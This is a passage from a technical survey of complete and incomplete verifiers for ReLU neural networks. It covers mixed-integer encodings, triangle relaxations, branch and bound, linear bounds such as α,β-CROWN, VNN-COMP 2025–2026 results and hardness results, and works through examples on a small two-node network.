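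The proof for linear specifications has a gap when the width is given separately in binary. It again uses the input as the certificate, on the grounds that a short one always exists. But if the specification requires x = 1/3 and the format has 2^100 binary places, the only solution is 1/3 rounded to 2^100 places, which is too long to write out. A complete proof would need a shorter description of such inputs and a way to run the network on them. The gap does not affect hardware formats, which typically have 4 to 64 bits.

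## 2017 to 2026: what complete verifiers do with the linear structure

A complete verifier always reaches the correct answer given enough time. For piecewise-linear networks, it can do so by solving one linear program per activation pattern. Because reachability is in NP, every instance can also be translated into a SAT formula or a mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size and given to existing solvers. The worst-case running time remains exponential, and practical verifiers try to avoid it by ruling out many patterns at once.

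### One ReLU node as a mixed-integer program

Suppose the weighted sum s of a ReLU node stays between l and u, where l < 0 < u. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual encoding of the node's output y. It adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ s − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·δ force y = 0, and y ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0. If δ = 1, then y ≥ s and y ≤ s force y = s, and y ≥ 0 requires s ≥ 0. So δ is the node's bit in the activation pattern.

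In the example network, the node h1 has the weighted sum x1 + x2. On the maximum-metric ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), this sum lies between −2 and 2, so the encoding is

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2δ, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − δ).

The node h2 gets the same conditions, with x1 − x2 and its own 0-1 variable. The conditions for both nodes, the four sides of the square and the condition 2·h1 > 3 + h2 can all be satisfied together exactly when class 2 wins somewhere in the ball. The point (1, 1) is a solution, with δ = 1 for h1 and δ = 0 for h2.

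Soltanalian used this encoding to test a theoretical construction, the 3-SAT network from the proof about random weight noise. For 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLU nodes, the solver's maximum matched the predicted maximum to within 10^−14.

### The triangle relaxation

If δ may take any value from 0 to 1, the mixed-integer program becomes an ordinary linear program. Eliminating δ leaves three conditions on each node:

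y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

The graph of ReLU between l and u lies inside a triangle. For h1, the triangle has corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and its upper side gives the constraint y ≤ s/2 + 1.

| Weighted sum s | True value of h1 | Values in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 3/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The error is largest at s = 0, where it is −l·u/(u − l). This is 1 for h1, but it would be 50 if the only known bounds on s were −100 and 100. Tighter bounds therefore reduce this error even when they do not determine which piece a node is on. Roth (2021) notes in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU node.

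Verifiers can handle other piecewise-linear activations in much the same way. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives exact and relaxed methods for leaky ReLU, clamps and step functions. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs and the same bounds of −2 and 2, the relaxation is again a triangle, with a largest error of 0.9.

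A linear program with a triangle for every node covers all activation patterns at once. For ε = 1/2, proving that the example network is robust at (0, 0) took four linear programs, one per wedge, but with triangles it takes only one. The weighted sum of h1 lies between −1 and 1, so 2·h1 is at most x1 + x2 + 1, which is at most 2, while class 2 requires 2·h1 to be more than 3.

The relaxation can also be too weak. Suppose the two scores together must not rise by more than 4.5 when the input moves by at most 1 in the maximum metric. The total rise is 2·h1 + h2, and its true maximum is 4, at (1, 1). The triangles only imply

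2·h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1,

which is 5 at (1, 1). There the relaxed program sets h2 to 1, although the network computes 0. Since 5 is above the limit and the true value is below it, this result decides nothing.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can now split the problem at h2. If h2 is inactive, it is 0, and the rise is at most x1 + x2 + 2, which is at most 4. If h2 is active, it equals x1 − x2, and the rise is at most 2·x1 + 2, which is at most 4. Both bounds are below 4.5, so the property holds and the verifier doesn't need to split at h1.

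Splitting at h1 first would have taken five linear programs instead of three. When h1 is active, the bound is still 5 at (1, 1), so the verifier has to split at h2 as well. With hundreds of nodes, a good order of splits can cut the running time from days to seconds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. It keeps a list of unsolved subproblems and computes a bound for each. It discards a subproblem if the bound rules out a violation, stops if it finds a real violation, and otherwise splits again. In the worst case it splits until every node is fixed and each remaining subproblem is a single activation pattern. Bunel and colleagues showed that the Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues is a special case of branch and bound. Reluplex first tries to repair violated ReLU conditions and splits a node only after repeated repairs. Its relaxation replaces the upper side of the triangle with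 y ≤ u, which for h1 allows an error of 2 instead of 1. In Bunel and colleagues' comparison, better bounds and splitting rules made the verifiers almost a hundred times faster.

### Bounds that decide a node

If the bounds show that s is never negative, the node is always active and y = s. If s is never positive, y = 0. Only the k undecided nodes need a triangle or a split, so there are at most 2^k patterns to consider, however many nodes the network has. In the example network, both weighted sums lie between 1/2 and 3/2 within radius 1/4 of the reference point (1, 0) in the maximum metric, so the problem is a single linear program. Around (0, 0), both nodes are undecided for every positive radius because both switching lines pass through that point.

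The fastest way to find bounds is to pass intervals through the layers, but this ignores how the nodes' values depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* illustrates the resulting loss of precision with the same two sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Each lies between −2 and 2 on the square, so interval arithmetic bounds their total between −4 and 4. But the total equals 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2.

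Linear bounds keep these connections. They replace each undecided node with a line above and a line below its graph, so substitution gives a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gave both lines the slope u/(u − l). Later methods optimise the lower slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example network under the sum metric, these bounds imply that 2·h1 − h2 is at most (2 + λ)·ε on the ball of radius ε around (0, 0). Class 1 is safe as long as this is at most 3, so the fixed slope of 1/2 proves robustness up to radius 1.2, and λ = 0 proves it up to the exact radius of 1.5.

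The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. It uses additional multipliers to include the conditions from earlier splits in the bound calculation, so it does not have to solve a linear program for every subproblem. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of subproblems in parallel.

### Diamonds and boxes

Linear bounds are easy to evaluate in both linear metrics. As with Lipschitz constants, the largest rise depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients in the maximum metric and on the largest absolute coefficient in the sum metric. For the total rise 2·h1 + h2 with ε = 1, the linear bound on the diamond is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.5. Its maximum there is 3, which is the exact maximum of the total rise. Replacing the diamond with the surrounding square would give 5.

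Boxes can also be used directly in interval arithmetic, and cutting one at a coordinate value gives two smaller boxes, while cutting a diamond this way does not give two diamonds. The older file format of the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, also suited boxes better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that this format could not express general linear constraints, which a sum-metric ball needs. The report describes several benchmarks with maximum-metric balls and none with a sum-metric ball.

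A tool that accepts only boxes can still handle the sum metric if the network computes the distance as an extra output, using two ReLU nodes per input, and the condition for a violation includes "distance at most ε". These additional nodes never need a split, because the triangle relaxation can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it, so every solution of the relaxed program lies inside the diamond.

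### The competition results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property for 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

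| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 600 s | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
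| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 80% |

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN solves many of them in about two seconds each.

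The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table was easier than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, partly because some of its instances change only a few pixels. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows the effect of undecided nodes more directly. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more of them. For example, if s lies between 1 and 3, a node that outputs s is always active, but

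s = 2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s)

computes the same value with two undecided nodes.

The 94% is not an estimate for neural networks in general, because it reflects which instances the benchmarks include. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed instances that simple bounds can prove, and the total depends on one benchmark of 1,080 small sentence-classification instances. Ladner and colleagues also included 60 instances from image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. In preliminary runs on 60,000 robustness questions about the same classifiers, α,β-CROWN reached the time limit on 2,994. For 36 of the 60 instances, it had needed more than 100 seconds in those runs or had not finished within 1,000. It solved 38 of the 60 in the competition.

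The 3-SAT benchmark uses essentially the reduction from the NP-completeness proof, with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas of up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which is consistent with NP-hardness because good search methods can solve random formulas of this size. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the others unsatisfiable. For the traffic signs, no tool proved any property, and all 36 instances that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples.

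The scoring reflects the same difference between NP and co-NP. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network. Tools do not yet have to supply evidence when they report that a property holds, but Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

### Memory for larger networks

Bound calculations need a lot of memory because they store matrices of coefficients as well as the network's weights. In 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* split them between two GPUs. For a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 nodes, dividing both the weights and the coefficients reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, this method has to use interval arithmetic for some nodes, which makes the bounds much worse. With six layers of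 256 nodes, they were off by up to 792.

Dividing only the weights left all bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method, α,β-CROWN completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. The remaining bottleneck in branch and bound is storing a set of optimised slopes for each undecided node. More memory allows larger networks to fit but does not reduce the number of splits they need.

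### Approximating the smallest perturbation

A verifier may look for the smallest distance r0 at which the class changes, instead of deciding robustness for a given ε. An incomplete method returns a safe radius r ≤ r0. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio r0/r of at most (1 − o(1))·ln n under the sum metric, where n is the number of nodes and o(1) tends to 0 as n grows.

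Their proof reduces from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. The sum metric suits this problem because it can count the chosen sets. A simple network shows the connection. It has one input per set, starts at 0, and computes

vi = 10·ReLU(xi − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(xi − 1),

which is 0 up to xi = 0.9 and 1 from xi = 1 onwards. For each element, it adds the vi of the sets that contain it and caps the result at 1. The score of class 2 is the total over all m elements, and class 1 has the constant score m − 1/2. Class 2 can win only if every element contributes, so the inputs above 0.9 must form a cover. The smallest perturbation is therefore between 0.9 and 1 times the size of the smallest cover.

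For the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, the smallest cover has two sets, and the class changes just beyond distance 1.95. Moving all three inputs to 1/2 would be a distance of only 1.5, but every vi would still be 0. Under the maximum metric, choosing all the sets requires no more distance than choosing one, so this reduction does not work for that metric.

The 3-SAT network g from the robustness proofs also rules out much weaker approximation guarantees in both metrics. The two classes have scores 1/2 and g(x) + ReLU(x1 − R), where R = 2^n and n is now the number of variables, and the reference point is (1/2, …, 1/2). If the formula is satisfiable, the class changes within distance 1/2 in the maximum metric and n/2 in the sum metric. If it is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere and the class changes only beyond distance R. Writing R takes n + 1 binary digits, so the network has polynomial size.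 Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest class change within a factor of 2^n/n in either metric.

Weng and colleagues also derived a lower bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so that bound is now unsupported. The hardness results above assume only P ≠ NP. They apply to the worst case, and the same paper reports much better ratios in practice. On small networks, its safe radii were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact values and were computed more than 10,000 times faster than with Reluplex.

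### Limits of convex relaxations

When each node is relaxed separately, better slopes can tighten the bound only so far, because the triangles don't capture how nodes in the same layer depend on each other. In the example, they allow h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at the same input. A joint relaxation of both nodes uses the smallest convex set that contains all combinations of inputs and node values the network can produce. A linear function has the same maximum on this set as on those combinations, so the bound on 2·h1 + h2 falls from 5 to the true value of 4. Describing such a set exactly can take a lot of computation, since k nodes can have 2^k patterns. Practical methods therefore relax small groups of nodes together.

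Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that joint relaxations are incomplete too, even if they capture finitely many nodes and layers as well as possible. They call this a "universal convex barrier". Branch and bound can overcome this barrier because each split replaces a relaxed node with an exact linear piece, but the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.
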